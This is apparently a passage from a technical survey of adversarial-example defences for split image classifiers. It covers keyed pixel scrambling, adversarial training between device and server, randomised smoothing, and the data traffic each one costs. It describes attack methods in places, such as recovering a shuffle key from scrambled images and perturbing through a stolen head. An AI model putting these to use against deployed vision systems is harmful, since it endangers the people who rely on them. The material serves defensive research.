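A key kept in ordinary storage is no safer than the head stored with it, and an attacker who extracts both can add the scrambling to the head-only attack. Shuffling and bit flipping don't obstruct the gradient, since shuffling only moves values and bit flipping only reverses their sign. FFX encryption is a greater obstacle because its table maps neighbouring brightness values to unrelated numbers. But it leaves half the values in each block unencrypted, and the attacker can restrict the perturbation to those.

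Even if the owner keeps the key in protected hardware that the device's user can't inspect, the scrambled image has to leave that hardware to reach the head. An attacker who can read it at that point can work out the whole shuffle from one image containing a block with 48 different values, and can use an all-black image to find which values bit flipping reverses. For FFX encryption, a 224 × 224 image has 3,136 blocks, so the attacker can try all 256 brightness levels in a single image.

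The owner could prevent this by also running the head inside the protected hardware. This may be feasible, since the first block of ResNet-50 has only about 0.9 MB of parameters. The attacker would then see only the features. If they had obtained the head's parameters some other way, they could record images with their features and train a linear layer h to make head(h(x)) match the recordings. This attack uses the bypass of Rusu and colleagues with features in place of labels, and would need no access to the tail. Without the parameters, the attacker could still train a surrogate on the recordings, or try random changes to an image and keep those that change the features most. Nobody seems to have measured how well these attacks work against a keyed head.

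### A separate key for every device

The method is best suited to an owner who trains the whole model, gives each device its own key, and keeps both the key and the head in protected hardware. The aim is for a perturbation developed on one camera to fail on the others.

Whether separate keys help depends on how the owner builds the heads. If each head only compensates for its own shuffle, one tail can serve every device, but all the devices make the same mistakes, so the separate keys are pointless. To make the mistakes differ, the owner has to retrain for each key, and training a single tail to work with all the resulting heads is likely to reduce accuracy. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) notes that a model performs worse when several clients train it together on images scrambled with independent keys than when a single client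 trains it.

If each device has its own tail instead, the tails need not be complete copies. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) adapts one published vision transformer to many keys. One version uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to each layer, so a server could store one shared tail and a small addition for each device. The paper's most accurate model, which was retrained in full, classified 83.40% of ImageNet images correctly, about 1.7 points below the original.

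They also tested an attacker who adapts the same public network with a different key and uses it to compute perturbations. That attacker is in much the same position as someone who has taken apart another device. The fully retrained models resisted this attack. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) likewise found that keys reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between models.

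Giving each camera its own key would probably make it harder to use one stolen camera to attack the rest, but it would help less against an attacker with a better source of perturbations. Rusu and colleagues used perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network with no key to attack a network defended by pixel shuffling, and the most effective of these reduced accuracy to 27.72%. The attack required neither a stolen device nor the defended network's parameters. Shuffling also does not affect a perturbation that changes every value in a block by the same amount, so an attacker could look for coarse perturbations of this kind that work under many keys.

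Separate keys also leave each device open to direct attack. Even if the hardware keeps the key secret, an attacker can still use Square Attack on a camera whose outputs they can read, or alter the features after they leave the head.

MaungMaung and colleagues studied an on-device scenario in which each device holds a complete network. Neither they nor the other teams working on keyed defences split the network or tested a key in protected hardware, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. A convincing test would have to include one attacker who can read the features and another who can see the final answers, since the original tests of the defence gave the attacker access to neither.

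## Adversarial training: what it needs and how it fared against a head-only attacker

Adversarial training tries to reduce the network's errors, whereas the defences covered so far mostly try to deny the attacker something, such as a usable gradient or a key. The defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Both defences that held up against Athalye and colleagues used adversarial training.

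Adversarial training also requires a lot from the defender. For each training image, the defender must compute a separate attack on the current version of the network, using the gradient of the final loss with respect to the pixels.

### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

minimise over θ the average over images x of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

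θ stands for all the parameters in both the head and the tail. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and the outer minimisation trains the network to keep that loss low. Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the defender approximates it with a few steps of PGD.

| Step | What the defender does | Gradient needed |
|---|---|---|
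| 1 | Chooses a random δ within the budget for each image | None |
| 2 | Runs x + δ through the head and the tail and computes the loss | None, but this takes both halves and the label |
| 3 | Works out how the loss changes with each pixel value | ∇ₓL, through the tail and then the head |
| 4 | Moves each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips δ to the budget | Only the signs of ∇ₓL from step 3 |
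| 5 | Repeats steps 2 to 4, often seven or ten times in all | ∇ₓL again, every time |
| 6 | Runs the finished adversarial example through the network and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss | The gradient with respect to the parameters, which reaches the head through the tail |

Step 6 is ordinary training on an altered image. Adversarial training adds the attack in steps 2 to 5, which needs both factors of the gradient, J(x) from the head and ∇_zL from the tail. A party with only the head or only the tail can't carry out the attack alone, however much computing power it has.

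With ten attack steps, adversarial training runs each image forwards and backwards through the network eleven times instead of once. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

### Results on whole networks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The best model classifies 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255, the best figure is 62.12%. The averages are 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 46.69% on ImageNet.

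Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a step before each activation function in networks that were already adversarially trained. The step replaces any feature close to its average value with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. Without it, the same networks scored 73.71% and 59.56%. The step's gradient is zero near the average, so some of the gain could come from gradient masking.

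Larger models and datasets have helped more. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, higher than any model in Bunzel's survey. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes earlier research on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

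Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

An owner who holds the whole network can adversarially train it before splitting it, and the split doesn't change its robust accuracy against altered images. That accuracy doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who alters the features directly.

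### Training across the split

If two organisations each hold part of the model, they have to run the adversarial training loop together. *DynSL* (2026) says that in the usual form of split learning, the device sends the server both features and labels so that the server can compute the loss. For adversarial training, the parties exchange features and gradients at every attack step without updating any parameters, then once more to update them.

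With the uncompressed ResNet-50 features from the earlier example, the traffic for one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images is:

- One exchange: 3.2 MB of features + 3.2 MB of gradients = 6.4 MB per image.
- Ordinary split training: 1.28 million × 6.4 MB ≈ 8.2 TB.
- Adversarial training with ten attack steps: 11 × 8.2 TB ≈ 90 TB.

One adversarial pass takes more than two years if both directions share a 10 Mbps link, and just over eight days at 1 Gbps. Training usually needs many passes, which two data centres with a fast connection could manage but a phone or a camera could not.

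No published experiment appears to have had two parties adversarially train the halves of one network. Recent research on split training has mostly addressed other problems, such as reducing traffic and keeping compromised devices from corrupting the model.

### Ways to reduce the traffic

The 4:1 reduction in bits per value mentioned earlier would cut 90 TB to about 23 TB. The parties could also use fewer attack steps. Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer for 200 passes on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, with one attack step per image, and then for 20 passes on full-size images with three steps. The model's accuracy was 73.0% on unaltered images and 52.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Using full-size images throughout raised these figures to 75.5% and 54.5%. Taking three steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference to robustness.

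If the two holders of a split ResNet-50 followed this schedule, they would exchange about 1,500 TB over all of training. The same number of passes with ten steps on full-size images would require them to exchange about 20,000 TB.

Single-step training throughout would need two exchanges per image, or about 16 TB per pass. *SORA* (2026) describes a single-step method that reached 57.26% ordinary accuracy and 18.56% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. An earlier single-step method, N-FGSM, reached 49.38% and 15.52%.

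Single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but not a longer one. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at 12/255 kept 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images but had 0% under AutoAttack. Two parties who trained this way to save traffic would have to run a longer attack from time to time to check that the defence still worked. Ten steps on 1,000 images would require about 64 GB of traffic, which is small compared with the training traffic.

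Another shortcut, "free" adversarial training, may suit split networks especially well. It uses each backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation, and it repeats each batch of images several times so that the perturbation can build up. In a split network, a single exchange could serve both updates, so each parameter update would need no more traffic than in ordinary split training. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) used this method to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It classified 59.05% of ordinary images correctly and about 27% under PGD at 5/255.

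The device could avoid the exchanges during the attack if it had a stand-in for the tail. In *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss*, Zihad, Owino and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to the end of the head and trained the head on that classifier's loss. The server trained the tail on the features it received and returned no gradients, which roughly halved the traffic. The method performed about as well as standard split learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

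The device could generate adversarial examples for training by attacking its own small classifier, then send the server only the finished examples' features. One pass over ImageNet would then transfer about 4 TB, less than ordinary split training. But the perturbations would exploit the small classifier's weaknesses, which may differ from those of the real tail. *FedProphet* (2024), which adversarially trains a network one module at a time, points out that making each module robust on its local loss is not enough to make the whole network robust.

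### A partner who sends false values

Joint training also depends on both parties sending correct values. Suppose the tail in the earlier stop-sign example reads z₂, but during the attack steps the server returns gradients as if it read z₁. The device then perturbs x₁, so the parties train the network to withstand changes that were already harmless, and it remains vulnerable to changes in x₂. If the server returns correct gradients for the parameter updates, accuracy on ordinary images stays high and the device's owner sees nothing wrong.

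The device could check a gradient by changing the features slightly and asking the server for the new loss, which should change by the amount the gradient predicts. This would catch mistakes, but a dishonest server could pass the check by computing both the losses and the gradients from a different tail. The device's owner could instead attack the finished system using its outputs, with a method such as Square Attack. This tests the tail that is actually deployed, though it may miss errors that a gradient attack would find.

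A server may have a motive to cheat, as in the attack by Fan and colleagues, where the server tampered with the gradients it returned.

The device can also cheat, because the server never sees the images and can't easily tell whether the features came from a strong attack, a weak one or random noise. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) uses a shared set of examples to protect split training from malicious devices that degrade the model. If those examples are ordinary images, a device that skipped the attack would probably pass the check, because leaving out adversarial training tends to raise ordinary accuracy. A better check would use adversarial examples, which the two parties would have to generate together. *SecureSplit* (2026) deals with a more direct threat, in which compromised devices plant backdoors through the features they send.

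### The CIFAR-10 test

Rossolini and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test of adversarial training against an attacker who has just the head. They trained three classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 with universal adversarial training, which uses one perturbation for many images instead of a separate one for each:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

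The networks were adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, then attacked at 16/255 with the targeted version of the head-only attack, aiming at each of the ten classes in turn. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten target classes. The last column is for a universal attack that used the whole network.

| Network | No attack | First quarter visible | Half | Three quarters | Whole backbone | Full-knowledge attack |
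|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.28% | 55.5% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.35% | 41.9% | 27.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| VGG16 | 85% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% |

When the attacker had the first quarter of the model, ResNet-50 kept about two thirds of its ordinary accuracy and VGG16 kept two fifths. ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 40.1% to 69.1% depending on the target class, compared with 10% for random guessing.

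The attack budget was twice the training budget of 8/255, and adversarial training usually offers much less protection against changes larger than those used in training. A test at 8/255 would have measured the defence against the size of attack it was trained to resist, and accuracy would almost certainly have been higher.

The test also has no undefended CIFAR-10 networks for comparison. The nearest figures come from Rossolini and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, which used the same kind of attack at the same budget on ordinary networks. With the first quarter visible and "tench" as the target, accuracy was about 20% for ResNet-50, 13% for VGG16 and 0.5% for MobileNetV2. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks did much better, especially MobileNetV2, so the training probably helped. It is impossible to say how much, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and far larger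 images.

The results may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker always aimed for a specific class. On ordinary ImageNet networks, the untargeted version of the attack, which only tries to cause errors, does more damage when the head is shallow. The 55.5% for ResNet-50 might therefore have been lower under an untargeted attack.

Accuracy under the full-knowledge attack is not a reliable lower limit either. The attacker who had the whole backbone but not the final classifier did more damage in 21 of the 30 combinations of network and target class. An attacker with all the parameters could have run the same attack, so a stronger full-knowledge attack must exist.

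Rossolini and colleagues' test shows that this form of adversarial training gives limited protection at twice the budget it was trained for. They had the complete networks during training, so the test provides no evidence about a defender who lacks some of the parameters.

Adversarial training may offer limited protection partly because it rewards a stable final output even if the features at the split point change. The head can pass on a perturbation if the tail learns to ignore it, but the tail may not ignore a different perturbation. Rossolini and colleagues suggest that a robust network should ideally stop perturbations in its early layers. An owner with the whole network could encourage this by penalising changes in the features at the split point.

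Two parties could also train on head-only perturbations, though nobody seems to have tried it. The device can compute these without the tail, so generating them would add no traffic. Training on each image with and without the perturbation would take two exchanges per image, or about 16 TB per pass. The device would need to recompute the perturbations as the head changed, and the network might resist this attack but remain weak against others.

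### Training the head on its own

A party with only the head can still train it to keep its features stable. Let head₀ be a frozen copy of the original head. The defender then solves

minimise over the head's parameters the average over x of [ the maximum of ‖head(x + δ) − head₀(x)‖² over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

The defender can run PGD on the distance between features instead of the final loss, which requires no labels, no access to the tail and no traffic. Comparing the new head's features with the original head's keeps them close to what the tail normally receives. If the defender compared the new head only with itself, the head could reach a perfect score by giving the same output for every image.

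Researchers already use label-free adversarial training on the image encoders of vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites two such methods, Robust CLIP and Sim-CLIP. These models resemble a split network, with the image encoder as the head and the language model as the tail. But an image encoder is a large network, while the head on a small device may have only a few layers.

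Stable features directly obstruct the untargeted head-only attack, which works by lowering the cosine similarity between the original and altered features. If no perturbation within the budget can move the features z by more than a distance r, and r is smaller than ‖z‖, the similarity can't fall below

√(1 − (r / ‖z‖)²).

For example, if the features can move by at most 30% of their length, the similarity stays above 0.95. In the simplified linear tail described earlier, the correct class's lead over each other class would then hardly shrink, but the sideways part of the movement could still change the answer.

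A small head may not be able to achieve such stability while keeping its features useful. Shafahi and colleagues note that good robustness often requires high-capacity networks, and a shallow head has few parameters. The objective also penalises movement equally in every direction, so training may mostly stabilise features that the tail ignores, as in the stop-sign example.

### Taking the head from a robust network

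The defender can also start with a head from a network that somebody else has adversarially trained. Shafahi and colleagues tested how much robustness remains if the other layers get only ordinary training. They took a wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 87.25% on unaltered images and 45.84% under PGD at 8/255. They divided the network into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained those on unaltered images.

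Retraining only the final blocks did not reduce robustness, and in some cases slightly increased it. As more blocks were retrained, robustness suddenly collapsed. A robust head is therefore most useful when the split comes late. An early split suits a weak device, but the server's ordinary training would then cover most of the network.

They also reused robust layers for new tasks. They froze an ImageNet ResNet-50, replaced its final layer, and trained the new layer on ordinary CIFAR images. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under PGD at 5/255.

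| New task | Source network | No attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Adversarial training of the whole network on the new task gave 53.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100 under the same attack. The borrowed layers gave about half that robustness or slightly less, with a small loss of ordinary accuracy. When the new task had very few images per class, borrowing layers worked better than adversarial training on that task.

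The new tail can have more than one layer. Shafahi and colleagues added several fully connected layers on top of the robust ones and trained them normally, and the robustness remained. Extra layers can also make PGD overstate a network's robustness. Adding five to an ordinary source network raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 6.61%, but a different attack, whose loss does not flatten out when the network is very confident, reduced it to zero.

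The defender of a split system therefore needs a complete model at some point, but not necessarily the one being defended. A device maker could adversarially train a whole network on public images, keep its early layers as the head, and let customers train their own tails. Neither side would need the other's parameters for the final system.

Other studies disagree about how reliably the robustness carries over. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) also froze robust layers and retrained the linear classifier on unaltered images. Ordinary accuracy rose, but robustness fell by more. The paper suggests that robust networks still contain some fragile features, which a classifier trained without attacks can rely on. The server's choice of tail can therefore undo some of the protection in the head.

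*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) finds that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, a final layer trained on unaltered data is also robust if adversarial training leaves each hidden unit responding to only one underlying feature of the data. Real networks are unlikely to separate features so cleanly, which may be why the experimental results differ.

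Shafahi and colleagues found a small loss in ordinary accuracy with robust source networks. But Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust ImageNet models often did better than ordinary ones on new tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself.

Later training can also erase a head's robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a robust CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 with almost no restriction, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell to 0.61%. They prevented this with a penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust network. A moderate penalty gave 79.35% ordinary accuracy and 17.61% under attack, compared with 72.05% and 17.70% when they froze everything but the last layer. They applied the penalty to the features just before the final layer, but in a split network the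 device could apply it to the features it sends, using only its own half.

### The guarantee that is lost without the tail

Keeping the features stable doesn't by itself ensure that the answer is stable. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out what else the defender needs to know when the tail is a single linear layer. As before, let w_k be the weights for class k and w_k · z its score. An altered image keeps its correct class y if

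‖head(x + δ) − head(x)‖ ≤ (w_y · z − w_j · z) / ‖w_y − w_j‖ for every other class j.

The left side is how far the features move. The right side is the correct class's lead over class j, divided by the most that lead can change per unit of feature movement. The condition works because a movement of length r can reduce the lead by at most r · ‖w_y − w_j‖.

Suppose a defender with only the head has established that the features of an image never move by more than 2. If the correct class leads the runner-up by 5 points and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the answer is safe up to a movement of 2.5. If that length is 10, the limit falls to 0.5 and there is no guarantee. The defender knows the features move by at most 2 but can't calculate the limit, because both the lead and the weights depend on the tail.

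Even with the tail, the condition can be too strict to be useful. Nern and colleagues trained linear tails on top of adversarially trained networks. Whenever an image met the condition, its classification withstood their attacks. But when they moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, almost no test image met it. A related upper bound on the average increase in loss was about 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

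They used an attack to measure how far the features moved, but an attack can miss the worst perturbation. A strict guarantee needs a proven upper limit on that movement. Tools such as auto_LiRPA can compute one, and they are well suited to a shallow head.

The two parties could in principle build a guarantee without revealing their parameters. The device would prove that no allowed perturbation moves an image's features by more than r, and the server would prove that no change of up to r in those features alters the answer. The server's part is much harder for a deep tail because, as Nern and colleagues point out, computing how sharply a general neural network can respond to small changes is intractable. The server would have to use a looser limit on that response, and the device would have to trust that the server had computed it for the tail actually in use.

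## Randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's answers

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without requiring anyone to compute how sharply a deep tail responds to small changes. It replaces the network's answer with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The noise limits how fast the vote can shift as the input changes, whatever the network's parameters. Anyone who can submit images and read the answers can run the vote and work out how large a perturbation it withstands. This is the clearest exception to the claim that every defence needs the complete model, though each vote requires running many noisy copies through the split network.

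### A majority vote with a guaranteed radius

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced the idea of proving robustness with a layer of random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put the noise on the image and proved the largest guarantee that the vote alone can support. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

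R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

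The formula comes from the worst case for the defender. Suppose the 1% of noisy copies that get a different answer all lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.58, from the original image, and the attacker must move the image that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse. As the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, a limit that depends only on the noise level.

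The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has every parameter, as long as they can't predict the noise. It also makes smoothing much easier to test than purification, because a radius for each image can be calculated from the model's answers.

### Small radii and many copies

A radius of 0.58 is small compared with the budgets of most attacks. Even a radius of 1.0 only allows changes such as 8 brightness steps in each of 1,000 pixels, according to Cohen and colleagues. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by that much. The resulting perturbation has a length of 12.2, about 21 times 0.58, though on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images the length is only 1.74. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of length 0.58 changes each value by less than half a brightness step. The guarantee therefore does not cover the head-only attack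 of Rossolini and colleagues at 10/255. Smoothing might still weaken that attack, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 990 out of 1,000 agree, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that p is above about 0.976, which lowers the radius from 0.58 to 0.49. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each image (calculate its guaranteed radius), which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture with a ResNet-50. *RRISE* (2026), which tries to predict the radius without all these runs, puts the time needed to certify 50,000 pictures at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

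Classifying a picture without calculating a guaranteed radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by using a change just inside the guaranteed radius to push the vote towards a tie. Abstaining could be as harmful as a wrong answer when a car is approaching a stop sign.

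*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it can certify an image wrongly, even though researchers usually keep the chance of this below 0.1%. It proposes networks whose design limits how fast their answers can change as the input changes, and scales them to a billion parameters. Their guarantees are not probabilistic, but they require building and training the whole network that way.

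### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

The formula applies to any classifier, but the radius is only useful if the classifier still recognises noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on such images. This training normally requires access to the whole model, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Their smoothed ResNet-50 classified 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1, compared with the 76% that Guo and colleagues reported for an ordinary ResNet-50.

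*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a denoiser D in front of it. The system takes a vote over f(D(x + noise)). The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, which is much easier than removing whatever an attacker added, as purification must. The guarantee covers D and f together, so knowing D doesn't help an attacker within the radius.

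They first trained D to reproduce the clean image, then adjusted it so that the classifier would give the same answer for the denoised image as for the clean one. The second stage needs gradients through the classifier, so when the classifier's parameters were hidden, they used gradients from a surrogate trained on the same dataset. The resulting denoiser also worked with the hidden classifier, much as adversarial examples transfer between networks.

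They applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without knowing anything about the models behind them. To limit the cost, they used 100 test images and 100 noisy copies of each.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, so it needed no training. The next table compares these methods on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown.

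| Method | Access to the classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 | Answers only | 4% | 0% |
| Smoothing a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | Full, during training | 49% | 37% |
| Denoiser trained with a surrogate, ResNet-50 | Answers only | 31% | 12% |
| Denoiser trained through the classifier, ResNet-50 | Gradients | 33% | 14% |
| Diffusion denoiser with a larger classifier | Answers only | 71.1% | 54.3% |

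The classifier in the last row has 305 million parameters, about 12 times as many as ResNet-50, and the diffusion model has 552 million, so the lead is partly due to size. Real gradients added only about two percentage points between the third and fourth rows. On CIFAR-10 the gap was wider, 41% against 20% at a radius of 0.5.

With a diffusion denoiser, access to the classifier matters less. In the CIFAR-10 results for this method listed in *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024), retraining the classifier raised certified accuracy from 63.0% to 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, and from 32.1% to 35.5% at 1.0. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also retrained the classifier and reported new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that the diffusion model's estimate of the noise is slightly off, which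 leaves a residue in the image. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns whose residue, in their search, most disrupted its predictions. A defender with the classifier's parameters can therefore still do better, but may not gain much.

### Training the denoiser from queries alone

A defender may not have a suitable surrogate, for example if the hidden model does an unusual medical task. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a denoiser using only queries. To estimate a gradient, they slightly changed one number at a time in the classifier's input, queried the new output scores, and divided the change in the loss by the size of the step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a full estimate would take about 3,072 queries. They therefore added an encoder that compresses the denoised image to 192 numbers and a fixed decoder that expands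 it again for the classifier. Estimating the gradient at the 192 numbers takes only about 192 queries.

This system certified 54.87% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and 35.50% at 0.5. A network trained on noisy images reached 60.64% and 41.19% at the same radii. The query-only method reached 19.16% and 5.06% without the encoder and with rougher gradient estimates. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) continues this approach with a different denoiser.

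Training a denoiser from queries took about 29 minutes per pass over the training images, compared with one minute using real gradients. At that rate, the full schedule of 600 passes would take about 12 days. If each of the 50,000 images needs one gradient per pass, the full schedule would also require nearly 6 billion queries, which would be far too expensive with a paid service.

The owner of a head that ends in a narrow bottleneck already has a similar arrangement, since they know every layer up to the bottleneck's short output and the tail is the black box. Without a bottleneck, estimating one gradient at the ResNet-50 features would take 802,816 queries. A cooperative server could make these queries unnecessary by returning the gradient at the features.

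### Noise before the head

In a split system, the most direct approach is for the device to make the noisy copies and run the head on each. It then sends the features to the server, which runs the tail on each set and counts the answers. Every copy has different features, so the device has to send them all. The table shows the traffic for uncompressed ResNet-50 features and the largest radius that the defender could certify with 99.9% confidence if every copy received the same answer.

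| Noisy copies | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 | Abstentions on ImageNet | Features sent | Time at 10 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 12% | 0.32 GB | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 4% | 3.2 GB | 43 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1% | 32 GB | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | not reported | 320 GB | 3 days |

The device also has to run the head once per copy. If the head does a fifth of ResNet-50's work, running it on 1,000 copies takes as much computation as running the whole network 200 times, and a device that could do that would not need to split the network.

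A bottleneck would reduce the traffic. If it shrank the features to 6 KB, as in the detector tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 1,000 copies would total 6 MB and take about five seconds to send. The head would still have to run 1,000 times, and someone would have to train the bottleneck to preserve the useful information in noisy images.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation based on a single run, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. But the calculation uses the derivatives of every layer up to the last and the weights of the last layer, so the method loses the advantage of needing only the model's answers. It also approximates the network as linear around each image. The statistical bound covers only the sampling error,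 not the error of this approximation, although Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal guarantee.

Averaging on the device would also cut the traffic. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to an image encoder and proves a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images. A device could run its head on many noisy copies and send only the average features, which take up 3.2 MB however many copies there are. This would directly limit the head-only attack, which works by lowering that similarity. The device's owner would not need the tail, but the guarantee would cover only the features. The paper extends it to the final answer for tasks that compare features by cosine similarity, which an ordinary tail does not do. The device would also still have to run the head on every copy.

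### Noise after the head

The server can instead add the noise itself. The device runs the head once and sends one set of features. The server then makes noisy copies of them, runs the tail on each and takes the vote. The traffic is the same as without a defence. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, 1,000 runs of the tail would take about a second on one graphics card.

The vote then gives a radius R_z for changes to the features. To turn this into a radius for changes to the image, the defender needs the head's Lipschitz constant L, the most by which the head can stretch a change:

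‖head(x + δ) − head(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for every image x and perturbation δ.

If δ is shorter than R_z / L, the features move less than R_z, so the answer stays the same. With R_z = 0.58 and L = 5, the radius at the image is about 0.12.

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) point out in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* that rescaling the features doesn't help. If the head made every feature five times smaller, L would fall from 5 to 1, but the same noise would then obscure the smaller features.

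Dividing by L is often too cautious. The head in the stop-sign example has a Lipschitz constant of 3 because it triples x₁. If the tail uses only z₂, which the head does not stretch, dividing by 3 makes the guaranteed radius three times smaller than necessary. Deeper heads make this worse, because the usual bound on L is the product of the separate layers' limits. Three layers that can each double a change give a bound of 8, even if no change gets doubled by all three.

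Zeng and colleagues avoided this by building the first layers to preserve distances, which keeps L at 1. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took about 8 seconds instead of 12, because only the later layers had to run on every noisy copy. At σ = 0.25, performance fell by 5.93%.

Zhong and Tandon trained the first layer to have a small constant and calculated a separate bound around each image. In one small example, the general bound was 4 but the bound near one input was 1. On CIFAR-10, their system certified 43.2% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22.0% for the original smoothing method. On ImageNet, it certified 43.2% at 1.0 and 31.2% at 2.0, where Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% and 19%. Adding noise after the head can therefore work better than adding it to the image, but the researchers trained both halves together in these experiments.

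The method worked best with a very early split. On MNIST, certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 was 62.3% with noise added after the first layer, 51.0% after the second and 49.4% after the third. The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50 split after its first convolution, which outputs 802,816 values, as many as the whole first block does. A device running only that layer would send 3.2 MB per picture.

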